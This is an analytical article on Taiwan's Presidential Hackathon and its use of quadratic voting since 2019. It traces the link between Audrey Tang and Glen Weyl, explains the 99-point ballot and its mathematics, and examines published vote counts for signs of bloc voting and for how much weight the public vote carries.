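# Quadratic voting in Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon and the ties between Audrey Tang, Glen Weyl and RadicalxChange

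## The contest, the people and the voting rule

The Presidential Hackathon is a yearly contest in which mixed teams of officials and citizens propose improvements to Taiwan's public services. The government started it in 2018 and a year later added a public ballot on the proposals, using a rule called quadratic voting. Each verified voter received 99 points. One vote for a project used 1 point, two votes used 4 and three used 9, so each further vote for the same project used more points than the last.

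Quadratic voting had come out of economic theory only a few years before Taiwan's national government used it in the Presidential Hackathon, and few public bodies had tried it. Tang and Peng (2019), in *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"*, called two ballots milestones in democratic governance: the Taiwanese one and one in the Colorado state legislature, which had used the same rule to vote on its budget priorities. Audrey Tang was the minister coordinating the Taiwanese contest, and so had an interest in praising it. The president hands out the contest's trophies in person. On 27 July 2019, President Tsai Ing-wen gave awards to five teams from a field of more than 100 proposals, as Taiwan's Presidential Office (2019) reported in *President Tsai attends Presidential Hackathon award ceremony*.

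### The hackathon as it began in 2018

The Presidential Hackathon lasts about three months, whereas a hackathon is usually a short event at which programmers and others quickly build something together. It also has more to do with administration than with code. In the international handbook (2020), its organisers describe the purpose as bringing together people who hold data, people who can analyse it and people who know the field, so that public services improve and civil servants get used to taking the initiative. The contest puts much of its emphasis on open data, meaning data that the state publishes for anyone to reuse. The theme in 2018 was social innovation. Each of the first two years drew more than 100 proposals, according to the handbook for the domestic contest, *2020 年總統盃黑客松活動須知* (2020).

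The best account of how the first year worked is archive.tw's *2019年總統盃黑客松第一次籌備會* (2019), a stenographer's transcript of a January 2019 meeting that Tang chaired to plan the second. The first call for proposals was open for only ten days. Teams could have up to ten members, and the organisers wanted each to include both officials and outside technical experts, with a facilitator to help them work together. They had noticed that many problems fell between agencies' responsibilities, and a team from a single office would probably keep doing what that office already did. Where a team lacked engineers, the organisers found some. Even so, one participant in the meeting put the share of civil servants at about 80 percent. One 2019 team had the kind of mix the organisers wanted: the national disease control agency, the New Taipei City health bureau and the health division of the electronics company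 HTC entered together with a plan to digitise pupils' flu vaccination records.

Three rounds of selection narrowed the field to roughly 20 shortlisted teams, then ten, then five winners, with coaching and workshops along the way. In 2018 judges chose the projects and the public had no vote. The judges scored projects on three criteria, with feasibility making up about 40 percent of the score.

The winners of the domestic contest get no prize money, although in 2020 the top two teams in the international track, which began in 2019, could each earn US$5,000 from a partner organisation. At the planning meeting, one participant said the contest offered coaching instead of cash. The domestic winners also receive a trophy in the shape of Taiwan, with a small projector underneath that shows the president presenting that same trophy. An official who needs another department to cooperate can switch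 it on in a meeting, and Tang called it "very useful in internal negotiations" in an interview published by PDIS, the government's Public Digital Innovation Space. Tang also said the trophy represents a government commitment to make, in the year after the award, whatever change in regulation, staffing or budget the winning prototype needs to become a public service.

It is harder to establish how far the government has met that commitment. Tang said in 2019 that it had delivered on all five of the first year's winners. The organisers' briefing for entrants, *2022總統盃黑客松徵件說明會* (2022), gives two examples of state money following an award. A 2018 winner with a project on emergency medical care applied for a grant from the national science and technology fund, and the Interior Ministry put the plan of a 2019 winner, Angels of the Aged, into its programme for 2020. Both are real steps towards adoption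 by government, but they come well before a working service.

### Tang, Weyl and RadicalxChange

Audrey Tang is a free-software programmer who joined the cabinet as a minister without portfolio, meaning one who runs no ministry. Tang held that post from October 2016 to August 2022, according to the Wikipedia entry *Audrey Tang*, and then became Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Tang also belongs to g0v, a volunteer community founded in 2012 that builds civic software and holds regular hackathons. The zero in the name replaces the "o" of "gov". Tang explains it as a way of showing the state, by open example, how to do something it does badly, without wanting to dismantle it. Some of the contest comes directly from g0v. The "wishing well" of 2019, where citizens could post a problem for somebody else to solve, copied a feature of g0v's grants, as Tang wrote in PDIS's *You make a wish,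 the whole people are "willing to"*.

Glen Weyl is an American economist at Microsoft Research. He and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, published *Radical Markets* in 2018. The book proposes ways to redesign economic and political institutions, including quadratic voting. Weyl and Tang spoke on a recorded call in November 2018.

RadicalxChange is both the movement that grew out of the book and the non-profit foundation that Weyl launched with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, to advance its ideas. Tang joined the foundation's board, unpaid, alongside the political philosopher Danielle Allen. So by the summer of 2019, Tang was introducing quadratic voting in Taiwan as a minister while helping to govern an organisation that existed partly to promote the method.

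### Why the price is a square

Under quadratic voting, casting v votes for one option uses v² points. The v-th vote alone uses v² − (v − 1)², or 2v − 1, points.

| Votes for one project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in points | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| Cost of the last vote | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

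The case for this price list over other rising ones depends on how a voter decides when to stop buying votes. Suppose a favourable result is worth u points to her, and she thinks one more vote has a probability p of bringing it about. Another vote is then worth p × u to her, and she buys until the next one would cost more than that. If she can buy fractions of a vote, she chooses the number of votes, v, that maximises puv − v². The slope of that expression, pu − 2v, is zero at v = pu/2. As long as p is the same for everybody, a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes.

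An example with whole numbers gives the same result. Suppose p is one in ten, which is far too high for a real ballot but keeps the arithmetic simple. For a voter who values the result at 60 points, each vote is worth 6, so she buys a third vote for 5 points but not a fourth for 7. For a voter who values it at 20, each vote is worth 2, so he buys only one. If one voter of the first kind supports a measure and two of the second kind oppose it, the measure loses by two to one under majority rule. Under quadratic voting it passes by three votes to two, and the side with more at stake (60 points against 40) wins.

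Under other pricing rules, votes would not be proportional to how much people care. At a flat price of 1 point per vote, the keen voter would keep buying votes as long as p did not fall, while anyone whose vote was worth less than a point would buy none. If v votes cost v³, a person who cared four times as much would cast only twice as many. Lalley and Weyl (2014) note in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic cost gives exact proportionality, because only a quadratic function has a slope that rises in a straight line.

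The argument therefore depends heavily on p being equal for all voters, an assumption Lalley and Weyl call marginal pivotality. They show that it is, strictly speaking, false when everyone votes in their own best interest. In a large electorate with a clear favourite, most voters face nearly the same p, but a rare extremist on the losing side may find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so the damage shrinks as the electorate grows.

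The derivation also assumes that people buy votes independently. Nine people who each cast one vote for a project spend 9 points in total, while one person who casts nine votes spends 81. A group can therefore spend fewer points on the same number of votes by spreading them over more people. Two voters can do this by agreeing to support each other's preferred projects. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, call collusion the rule's most concerning disadvantage.

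Finally, voters must have another use for their points. The voter in the example stops at three votes because she would rather keep 7 points than spend them on a fourth vote. If she had no other use for her points, she would spend them all, and her vote total would show nothing about how much she cared.

### Money and points

In the original proposal, that last condition is met automatically because votes cost money. Tang and Peng call Weyl and Posner the inventors of quadratic voting, but Lalley and Weyl credit the economists Groves and Ledyard with first suggesting quadratic prices for collective decisions, and Hylland and Zeckhauser with an early form of the argument above. Weyl's contribution was to apply the rule to a choice between two options. People buy votes for or against, pay the square of the number in dollars, and can spend the money they don't use on anything they like.

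Lalley and Weyl prove that this version of the rule is asymptotically efficient, meaning that the expected loss from choosing the option with less total value, as a share of what is at stake, falls to zero as the number of voters grows. They assume that there are two options, that voters know their own values but not each other's, and that all the values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

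The hackathon gives every voter the same budget of points, which Weyl calls voice credits, instead of selling votes for cash, which almost no government would do. This removes the advantage of the rich and prevents a single extremist from buying an election. But it also changes what a vote total means. For example, one voter might value two projects at 60 and 20, and another might value them at 6 and 2. If votes cost money, the first voter would buy ten times as many as the second. With equal budgets, the two fill in identical ballots, because each wants to cast three votes for the first project for every one for the second. The votes still show how each person ranks and weighs the projects, but not how much that person cares compared with anyone else.

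The theorem therefore does not carry over directly. Georgescu and colleagues, who formally modelled the fixed-budget rule with several options, observed that it had "not yet been rigorously studied". In their model, the payment plays no part in the voter's calculation. They still argue that the good results should transfer in large populations, because when votes cost money, each person spends less as the electorate grows, so eventually any budget is big enough that the limit stops mattering. The weak point is that people spend little in the money version because they can keep the rest, whereas unspent points are worth nothing once the ballot closes, so voters have every reason to use them up. The model also elects a single winner, while the hackathon's first round picks about 20.

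Tang has made a stronger claim for the ballot, that voters "feel that they don't have to do strategic voting" because the marginal cost and the marginal return of each vote stay equal. Voters may feel this way, but they can still have an incentive to vote strategically. Georgescu and colleagues prove that under quadratic voting with several options, with or without a fixed budget, a voter can sometimes gain by placing another option above her true favourite. In the hackathon, for example, somebody whose favourite is certain to be shortlisted does better to move points to a second choice near the cut-off, where p is higher. On another occasion Tang called quadratic voting the best voting method "under some circumstances", which is easier to defend.

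### The 99-point ballot

With 99 points, a voter can give one project at most 9 votes, which uses 81 points. The remaining 18 cover 4 votes for a second project (16 points) and one vote each for two more, making 15 votes in all. A voter who spreads all 99 points evenly can cast more votes, such as 3 each for eleven projects (33 in all) or one each for 99 projects. Someone who gives a project 9 votes has nine times as much influence on its total as someone who gives it one vote, but uses 81 times as many points.

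With 100 points, a voter could have used them all by giving one project 10 votes. With 99, the most a voter can give one project is 9 votes, which leaves 18 points. Tang has said of this leftover that "nobody wants to squander their money, even though it's just tokens". In Tang's telling, the voter finds a second project, gives it 4 votes, then keeps looking because 2 points remain. After noticing projects that complement each other, the voter may take back some of the original 9 votes and settle on 7 votes each for two projects. Tang describes this effect but does not give it as the reason for choosing 99 points over 100.

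Voters do not have to behave this way. The organisers' voting guide for 2021, *民眾平方投票說明* (2021), allows people to leave points unused and to revise their ballots until voting closes. It also states the rule backwards, giving 4 votes for 2 points and 9 votes for 3, which would require fewer points for each extra vote and reward concentration. The manual for 2026, *民眾票選操作說明手冊* (2026), states the rule correctly and keeps the 99 points.

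### Quadratic funding

A related formula applies the same idea to money for public projects. Under quadratic funding, donors give what they like and a matching fund tops up the total. The project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, as the blogger Theo puts the rule in words:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If nine people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 9 and the project receives $81, of which the matching fund pays $72. If one person gives $9, the square root is 3, the project receives $9 and the fund adds nothing. The connection with voting is that √c is the number of votes c points would buy, so a project's funding is the square of its vote total. The weakness carries over too. A donor who can pass off one $9 gift as nine gifts of $1 collects the full $72 match, so a quadratic funding scheme, like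 a quadratic ballot, needs a reliable way to check that each participant is a different person.

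## How quadratic voting entered the 2019 contest

Tang and Weyl discussed quadratic voting on a recorded call on 21 November 2018. They talked mostly about petitions, and neither mentioned the Presidential Hackathon. Eight weeks later, quadratic voting came up at a planning meeting for the hackathon, and by the end of June 2019 the public had voted with it. The transcript of the call is on archive.tw, a site of meeting records that Audrey Tang and Bestian Tang maintain.

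### The call about petitions

Fang-Jui Chang, a service designer at PDIS, joined Weyl for the call. She worked with a network of about 70 civil servants in 34 ministries who were meant to get their departments to cooperate on public issues. Many of those issues came from the Join platform, which Tang said 5 million of Taiwan's 23 million people used. If a petition there collected 5,000 signatures within two months, the responsible ministry had to reply point by point. The network picked two cases a month for closer work. About 100 petitions were open at a time, and perhaps five would reach the threshold.

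People could sign as many petitions as they liked. Tang compared this to approval voting, in which voters can support any number of options but give each only one vote, and asked whether that was good enough for setting an agenda, as opposed to sharing out resources. Weyl preferred a quadratic system. He said that joining a protest shows that an issue matters a great deal to someone because it takes more effort than signing a petition, and he wanted to give people a more private way to show that. A petition with passionate supporters might then need only 300 signatures, while one that people signed for entertainment might need 10,000 or 15,000.

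Tang suggested that if people gave up their chance to sign anything else, the threshold of 5,000 signatures could fall to its square root, or about 70 people. That figure depends on how many credits each person has. For 71 people to produce 5,000 votes, each would have to cast about 71, which requires 5,041 credits. In the demonstration Weyl gave a few minutes later, voters had 100 credits, enough for ten votes on one issue. With 100 credits each, a petition would need 500 supporters who spent all their credits on it, which is a tenth of the existing threshold but about seven times Tang's figure.

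The demonstration was a poll that Weyl and his colleagues had made for an American political candidate. It listed policies such as a tax cut for the wealthy and background checks for gun buyers, and users could spend credits for or against each. Weyl said people who took it often told him they had learned something about their own preferences, because they had never had to weigh one issue against another.

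Chang was less concerned with how people vote than with what they notice beforehand. She said that somebody in an echo chamber may never see the other side of an issue. Weyl replied that quadratic voting gives campaigners a reason to talk to people who disagree with them. Under an ordinary vote, making an opponent less hostile achieves nothing unless she changes sides, but under quadratic voting she might cast one vote against a measure instead of three, which improves its net total by two. This argument only works if people can vote against things, because otherwise a project's opponents have no votes against it to withdraw.

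Tang asked about this difference just after looking at WeTrust, a charity fundraising site where donors could support causes but not oppose them. Weyl thought that votes against could become a tool of censorship, but that without them people could not push back against a hateful petition. Tang had already seen the first problem on Join, where users had been voting down good arguments to hide them. In response, the site began to sort comments by whichever was larger, the number of votes for or the number against, so that a heavily disliked argument rose to the top. Weyl proposed that votes against should use up credits too, so that anyone trying to censor something would have fewer credits left for other votes. Tang imagined giving each user a new supply of credits every month.

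Any such budget requires the site to know who is spending it. Weyl said this would take "a more persistent identity than just an SMS code", and Join checked its users by SMS code. Join users could go by a pseudonym, but the pseudonym stayed the same over time and was linked to a phone number. That is probably persistent enough for a short ballot, but it doesn't stop one person with several phone numbers from voting several times.

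By the end of the call, Tang had offered a web address for a prototype and suggested trying the idea on a test version of Join or at the weekly meetings of vTaiwan, a g0v project. Weyl offered advice and said he could find developers in his movement. He also said that such ideas would succeed only if they became part of the public's own sense of legitimacy, and that the public would reject them if a state imposed them.

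### From petitions to the hackathon

In later accounts, Weyl and Tang both bring the hackathon into the story earlier than the transcript does. In the video interview *Is Technology at War With Democracy?*, Weyl recalls that Buterin introduced him to Tang in 2018 and that he and Tang started working on quadratic voting for the hackathon. Tang's version, from a 2021 conversation also published on archive.tw, is closer to the record. Tang remembered seeing a tweet by Buterin about quadratic funding in November 2018, when Taiwan's government was looking for better voting methods for the hackathon or for citizens' initiatives. Quadratic funding was the initial attraction, but quadratic voting, which Tang called "a cheap and cheerful thing to implement", took over because it was the easiest part to explain.

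The two accounts can both be roughly true. Weyl and Tang agreed to continue by email, and may have gone on to discuss the hackathon there. Tang was on the November call and chaired the January planning meeting, so Tang is the person most likely to have brought the idea from the call to the meeting.

The hackathon was also an easier place to try quadratic voting. A quadratic petition system would have restricted 5 million users who could already sign whatever they wanted, and changed which petitions ministries had to answer. The hackathon had no public vote to replace. It had a fixed list of proposals and a closing date, so voters could be given a single budget of points without monthly refills. Its shortlist also had only about 20 places, and under Tang's own distinction, approval voting looked less adequate when places were scarce.

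### The planning meeting of 17 January 2019

Quadratic voting appears only once in the January transcript on archive.tw, in a discussion of publicity. The participants were deciding whether to promote the contest in internet slang or in the formal style of an international event. One of them said there could be innovative ways of voting, "for example quadratic voting", but that whether to advertise the contest as the craziest ever was a separate question for each audience. The example is in brackets in the transcript, and participants had ten working days to edit their remarks before publication, so somebody could have added it afterwards. The group did not debate quadratic voting or compare it with any other voting rule.

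They spent much longer on whether the public should vote at all and how much the vote should count. The organisers wanted more people involved than in 2018, and their draft added public participation to "impact", one of the three criteria judges used to score proposals. A participant asked whether the public vote would therefore make up 30 percent of the score, and was told that it would.

Others objected that teams would canvass for votes, and that a popular vote would put proposals about the internal workings of government at a disadvantage, because a problem there could be important without meaning much to the public. One participant suggested treating the vote as a bonus instead, with a guaranteed place for the top two projects, and another said that a selection for the national identity card had worked that way. The group decided to count the public vote in the first round, where canvassing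 would do less damage. The second round would keep the 30 percent for social impact, but the judges would award it.

Quadratic voting does little to limit canvassing. A voter recruited by a friend can give that friend's project the maximum of 9 votes if he cares about no other, three times as many as it would get from a voter who reads the whole list and spreads her points evenly over eleven projects. BlockTempo, a news site about blockchains, quotes Tang as saying that votes in the hackathon do not become too concentrated, because points are limited and piling votes onto one project uses so many of them. But this limit applies to each voter separately, so a team can get around it by bringing in a hundred friends, who each have 99 points of their own.

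Someone at the meeting also feared an attack on the voting website, and was told that voters could log in through Join. This saved the organisers from building their own identity system, but it meant relying on the text-message check that Weyl had described in November as too weak for a system of credits. Tang thought at the time that 5,000 phone numbers were hard to get. But influencing a shortlist of around 20 places would take fewer numbers than reaching 5,000 signatures on a petition. Ten extra phone numbers could add up to 90 votes to one project's total.

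The participants also agreed not to call the ballot a referendum. One said the name should match the reality. The word would have implied that the result was binding, which nobody at the meeting proposed. One speaker was happy to let a public vote decide the entire order of the citizens' "wishing well" list, but only because no agency would have to take up the top wish.

### When should the judges score?

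A month later, on 18 February 2019, the organisers held a Presidential Hackathon meeting on the voting method. By then they already assumed that the judges would account for 70 percent of the first-round score. One speaker asked whether the judges should vote after the public result came out. Another warned that when organisers mobilise large numbers of people, those people expect the result to be strongly binding.

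The order of judging and voting matters because the judges' 70 percent of the score is enough to overrule the public. Suppose judges and voters both score projects from 0 to 100. If one project gets the highest possible public score and another the lowest, the first leads by 30 points in the combined total, but the judges can cancel that lead by scoring the second 43 points higher. Judges who already know the public result can work out what would reverse it instead of scoring the projects only on merit, and even judges who don't do this could come under suspicion. At the Presidential Hackathon meeting, somebody suggested that the judges finish a few days earlier, and Tang agreed. The next speaker explained that nobody should feel the judges had looked at the result and then suddenly thrown in their 70 percent.

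The public's influence depended on both the weight of its vote and how the organisers converted vote totals into scores, but in January they did not discuss the conversion. If three projects received 600, 100 and 50 votes, scaling every total to the leader's would give them 30, 5 and 2.5 of the available 30 points. Using only the ranking, with full marks for first place and none for last, would give them 30, 15 and 0. Ranking ignores the size of the leader's margin, which quadratic voting is meant to measure, so it would lose much of the benefit of the rule.

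These figures come from planning discussions, and the organisers may have changed them before the ballot opened. During the 2019 contest, Tang confirmed the basic combination of a public quadratic vote and a panel of experts who used range voting, in which each judge scores every proposal on a fixed scale. Under the January plan, the public had a say only in who reached the first shortlist, but Tang described both methods together as the way "we select at the end five winning teams", which could give the impression that the public helped choose the winners directly.

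### The 2019 contest

Teams could enter from 17 March to 14 April 2019, according to *Presidential Hackathon kicks off* (2019), the launch notice from the cabinet (the Executive Yuan). That gave them four weeks, compared with ten days the year before. The theme was "smart nation". The January planners' wish for more public involvement explains the new voting system better than Tang's later account that competition had become fiercer, since both years drew more than 100 proposals.

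The public ballot must have taken place between the close of entries and 27 June, when Tang and Peng wrote that the hackathon had "successfully adopted" quadratic voting. The January timetable scheduled the next stage to start in early May, so the ballot was probably held in late April or the first days of May. The exact dates, number of voters and vote totals are hard to establish, and the earliest official count that is easy to find is from 2020. Without the 2019 totals, there is no way to tell whether the public vote moved any teams onto or off the shortlist of about 20, or which ones. Tang and Peng wrote that the new method would bring the results closer to what people need, but they gave no figures.

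After the first round, ten teams remained. A Presidential Hackathon working meeting in March had planned for those ten to come to the Presidential Office, where five would win. Tang has described convening the judges as a role that involves never voting a team out. The ceremony took place on 27 July, six days later than the launch notice had announced, and Tang read out the winners' names. The table combines the Presidential Office's list of winners with the project descriptions on the Presidential Hackathon website.

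| Winning team | Project | Entered by |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding Team | An information platform for families who choose hospice care at home | Ministry of Health and Welfare |
| Angels of the Aged | A list, drawn from government data, of older people with a high need for housing support, so that officials can approach them first | Interior Ministry and Ministry of Health and Welfare |
| Judicial Yuan | Court judgments in plain language, and machine learning that picks out the sentencing factors in drink-driving cases | The Judicial Yuan, which heads the court system |
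| Loan Alert | Detection of fraudulent loans and of the stripping of company assets | Individuals |
| Gov Data Opener | A tool that helps people request and use open government data | Individuals |

The five finalists that did not win had worked on pupils' flu vaccination records, public spending audits, marine litter, carers for hospital patients and water pollution on farmland. Individuals had entered only two of the ten finalists, and both won. At most, the public vote helped those two teams get onto the first shortlist, because two more rounds of judging came between the vote and the awards.

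Tang has also said, in a comment about foreign inventors, that Taiwan uses new methods such as quadratic voting ["within months"]. That is correct if counted from Tang's call with Weyl, about five or six months before the ballot, but not from the method's invention, since Lalley and Weyl had written up their version of the rule by 2014.

### The vote in Colorado

The other "milestone" that Tang and Peng named took place in Colorado in April 2019, at about the same time as the Taiwanese ballot. They attributed it to the "state legislature", and in another talk Tang called the voters the "Colorado State Congress". Both descriptions are probably too broad. BlockTempo attributes the vote to the Colorado House of Representatives, one of the legislature's two chambers. In the 2021 conversation Tang was more specific, saying that the ruling party, the Democrats, had used the method to rate the importance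 of bills. Together, these accounts suggest that House Democrats were deciding among themselves which spending bills should come first.

A vote of that kind is a much smaller event than a state legislature adopting a new voting system. The conditions also differ from those in Taiwan. Legislators from one party know each other and can be identified without a phone number, so false accounts are not a concern. But they can easily trade support for one another's bills, and quadratic voting handles such trades badly. Voters in the hackathon were mostly strangers, so these trades are harder to arrange there unless a team organises them.

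According to BlockTempo, the advantage in Colorado was that the members found the outcome easier to accept. Acceptance matters in a party that has to vote together afterwards, but it does not show that the ranking was better than one from a simple show of hands. The bills that members ranked still had to pass both chambers, just as the public's favourites in Taiwan still depended on the judges.

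## What the vote counts show, 2020 to 2026

The organisers of the Presidential Hackathon published the number of voters and votes each project received in the 2020 ballot and several later ones. These totals make it possible to check how voters used their points and how often the judges agreed with them. The organisers do not publish individual ballots, so the averages, shares and rankings below are calculated from the totals, and any account of how particular groups voted is an inference.

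### How much of the score came from the public

In 2020 judges and voters together chose the shortlist of 20 teams, and judges alone made the two later cuts. The Presidential Hackathon (2020) handbook gave 30 percent of the first-round score to innovation, 40 percent to feasibility and 30 percent to social impact and citizen participation. A note in brackets weighted judges at 70 percent and citizens at 30 percent, but it was unclear whether the citizens' 30 percent applied to the whole score or only to the last criterion.

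The Presidential Hackathon's *2021 年總統盃黑客松 活動須知* (2021) applies the 70/30 split only to the social impact criterion. That criterion was 30 percent of the score, so the public ballot's 30 percent share of it came to 9 percent of the total. The organisers probably meant the same in 2020, because the two sets of rules are otherwise very similar. Under the Presidential Hackathon's *2026 總統盃黑客松 活動須知* (2026), social impact counts for 40 percent of the score and the ballot for 12 percent.

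The public ballot's 9 percent share of the score is much less than the 30 percent that some of the planners had in mind in 2019. Judges can cancel the largest possible lead in the ballot by scoring a rival about 10 points out of 100 higher on everything else, whereas a 30 percent share would have required about 43 points.

Teams could also earn a bonus of up to 10 percent by answering a request from the civic wishing pool, which worked like the "wishing well" of 2019. If the organisers applied the bonus to the whole score, a good answer to one request could be worth slightly more than first place in the ballot. PDIS's *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together* (2020) predicted that the bonus would be a key factor, because one or two points, or even a fraction of a point, often separated the teams that advanced from those that did not. By the same reasoning, the 9 percent for the ballot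 could decide whether a team near the cut-off advanced.

People had posted 955 wishes by the end of 2023, according to the Presidential Hackathon's *2024總統盃黑客松 宣傳說明會* (2024), which also lowered the maximum bonus to 5 percent. The 2026 rules have no separate bonus, and judges instead consider the wishes as part of social impact. The rules also add a NT$200,000 prize to the trophy that each of the five winning teams receives.

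The voting rule, including the 99 points, has hardly changed. In 2026 voters verified both an email address and a phone number on the Join platform. In 2023 the organisers planned to use the same method to choose some of the international track's judges. People from any country would get 99 points to spend on the candidates, according to a Presidential Hackathon planning document.

### Turnout

| Year | Ballot | People | Leading project | Its supporters | Its votes | Votes per supporter |
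|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6–13 May | 9,536 | No. 67 | 970 | 4,269 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 10–15 June | 5,400 | No. 184 | 419 | 3,389 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 2–13 June | 6,824 | No. 4 | 627 | 3,467 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 17–28 August | 7,267 | No. 65 | 1,742 | 15,082 | 8.7 |

These figures come from the Presidential Hackathon's vote tables for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Totals for 2021, 2025 and the ballot of 1 to 10 September 2026 are hard to find.

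The organisers reported that 10,713 people took part in 2020 and 9,536 of them voted. For later years they reported only the number who took part. If that number includes people who logged in but never voted, turnout fell further after 2020 than the table suggests. Even in 2020, voters amounted to only about one in 500 of the 5 million people who, according to Tang, used Join.

### Did rising prices spread the votes?

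Tang has argued that requiring more points for each extra vote on a project prevents polarisation as well as concentration. The claim about polarisation is hard to test because voters in the hackathon can support projects but not oppose them. A proposal that many people detest therefore looks the same in the table as one they have never heard of.

The totals give some evidence of how widely people spread their votes. The 250 projects in the 2020 table received about 107,600 votes. Their supporter counts add up to about 26,100, so the average voter backed 2.7 projects. In their 2021 voting guide, the organisers of the Presidential Hackathon wrote that the method encourages people to learn about different proposals. The low average suggests that most people considered only a small share of the projects, although they may have read more proposals than they voted for.

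Some projects had supporters who spent most of their points on them. No. 204, a plan to track the supply of face masks with a blockchain, received 3,633 votes from 452 supporters, or about 8 each out of a possible 9. For the average to be that high, at least 52 percent of them must have given it 8 or 9 votes, which uses 64 or 81 of a voter's 99 points. No. 199, an education project, and No. 248, a farming and employment scheme, also averaged nearly 8 votes per supporter.

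The most extreme case was No. 65, a 2024 project about trusts for older people. It received 15,082 votes from 1,742 supporters, at least 65 percent of whom must have given it the maximum of 9. Nearly a quarter of that year's voters supported it. It received about 22 percent of all votes in a field of more than 150 projects, and 2.6 times as many as the runner-up. Making each extra vote for a project use more credits than the last did not prevent this concentration, which is the kind that the planners of 2019 had feared from canvassing.

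Some votes do not reflect a considered judgement. In 2024, 60 people gave a total of 98 votes, an average of fewer than two each, to an entry listed as "title to be added 123". They may have been friends of the team, but a few dozen supporters is evidently a weak sign of public interest.

### The marine and electricity projects

Five of the seven projects with the most votes in 2020 were about the sea. They covered fish stocks, fishing spots, marine waste and safety at sea (two projects). Each had between 818 and 970 supporters and averaged 3.8 to 4.4 votes per supporter. Four of the five had consecutive entry numbers, from 65 to 68.

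A voter who wants to help five projects about equally can give 5 votes each to two of them and 4 each to the other three, which uses 98 points and averages 4.4 votes per project. The totals are therefore about what a single group of 800 or 900 people would produce by spreading nearly all their points over the five entries.

Widespread public interest in fishing is a less likely explanation, because two projects for fishing boats should then have done better. No. 70, which proposed to turn fishing boats into floating weather stations, received 134 votes from 74 people. No. 46, a distress device for inshore fishing boats, received 279 votes from 97 people.

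Six entries on electricity and related technology (Nos. 147, 148, 149, 160, 163 and 188) formed a second cluster. Each had 563 to 759 supporters, who gave it an average of 3.1 to 4.4 votes. Giving 4 votes to each of six projects uses 96 points, so these figures also fit a group that divided its points among allied entries. Together, the two clusters made up 11 of the 250 projects and received about 30 percent of the votes.

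The identities of these voters are unknown. The Coast Guard Administration later posted the organisers' 2021 voting guide on its website, which suggests that at least one public body publicised the ballot, but it does not show who voted in 2020. The supporters may have sincerely liked all the projects they backed. Bloc voting is not fraud, and the 2021 and 2026 rules do not forbid it.

### How allies gain from spreading their points

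Suppose two voters each care about only one project, and their projects differ. If they act alone, each gives their own project 9 votes, using 81 points. If they agree to give 7 votes to each project, each voter uses 98 points and each project receives 14 votes. Some of the extra votes come from spending leftover points, but most come from the quadratic rule, because the first 7 votes for the other voter's project use far fewer points than another 7 votes for one's own.

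In Tang's example, a voter discovers two complementary projects and gives each 7 votes. A voter who had made a deal could cast the same ballot, so the vote totals cannot show whether a voter found a second good proposal or made a deal.

The same arithmetic works for larger groups. If 800 people want five projects to succeed and divide into five teams of 160, with each member giving 9 votes to the team's project, each project receives 1,440 votes. If they all split their points among the five projects, which they can arrange only if they know about each other, each project receives about 3,520 votes, close to the actual totals of the marine entries.

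Strangers can easily break such deals, however. In the example with two voters, either one could accept the other's 7 votes but give 9 to their own project, for a total of 16. The partner could not detect this from the published totals, and voters can change their ballots until the last day. Colleagues whose employer has entered several projects have less reason to cheat, because they may be glad to see any of those projects win. Existing organisations are therefore better placed to make these deals than loose groups of citizens.

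Critics of quadratic voting object to the risk of collusion, and also that some groups can organise much more easily than others. A large agency can reach hundreds of employees with one email. People who care for sick relatives at home may be just as numerous and have more at stake, but they have no common mailing list.

In *Decentralized Society* (2022), Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Vitalik Buterin responded to this kind of problem by proposing to give less weight to votes from people who are closely connected, for example because they belong to many of the same groups. A full discount could treat the two voters above as one person. The 98 points they spend together on each project, 49 each, would then buy about 9.9 votes instead of 14, and nearly all the benefit of the deal would disappear.

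The connections would be hard to measure. The organisers would need to know a great deal about voters' jobs, memberships and friendships, and people who wanted to keep their full influence would have a reason to hide their connections. A discount would also reduce the votes of colleagues who reached the same opinion independently. Taiwan does not appear to have adopted one. The 2026 Presidential Hackathon voting manual describes no such adjustment, and the phone and email checks would not provide the necessary information.

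### Would an ordinary vote have given a different result?

There seems to be no published evaluation in which people voted on the same hackathon projects by both quadratic voting and an ordinary method. As a rough substitute, the supporter counts show what would have happened if everyone had backed the same projects but each supporter had counted as one vote, as in approval voting.

In all four years with published totals, the project with the most votes also had the most supporters. In 2020, 19 of the 20 projects with the most votes were also among the 20 with the most supporters. The only difference is that No. 191, a drinking straw made from sugar cane, replaces No. 87, a firefighting project. On this evidence, measuring how strongly people felt made almost no difference to which projects were in the public's top 20.

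Quadratic voting made more difference to the order. The 11 marine and electricity projects fill the first 11 places in 2020 when projects are ranked by number of supporters. Four other projects move into the top ten when the ranking is by number of votes, including No. 204, which rises from twelfth to third. Quadratic voting therefore gave projects with fewer but more committed supporters some help in competing with the two clusters.

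The comparison is seriously limited because people might vote differently under another rule. In an approval vote, supporting one more project doesn't use up any votes, so voters would probably support more projects. If each person had only one vote, the marine group would have had to choose among its five entries or split its support.

### From the ballot to the shortlist

Of the 20 projects with the most votes each year, 10 reached the organisers' shortlist in 2022, 7 in 2023 and 12 in 2024. If votes had been unrelated to selection, only two or three a year would have done so. This does not prove that the votes got them shortlisted. Judges may have liked the same proposals for their own reasons, and a team that can find hundreds of supporters may also be good at writing an application.

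The exceptions are more informative about the limits of the public's influence.

| Year | Project | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No. 67, marine resources and safe fishing | 4,269 | Not among the winners |
| 2020 | No. 2, finding public land for more trees | 292 | Winner |
| 2020 | No. 269, polluting factories on farmland | 234 | Winner |
| 2022 | No. 184, workers' rights | 3,389 | Not shortlisted |
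| 2022 | No. 2, compressor maintenance at oil refineries | 1,000 | Not shortlisted |
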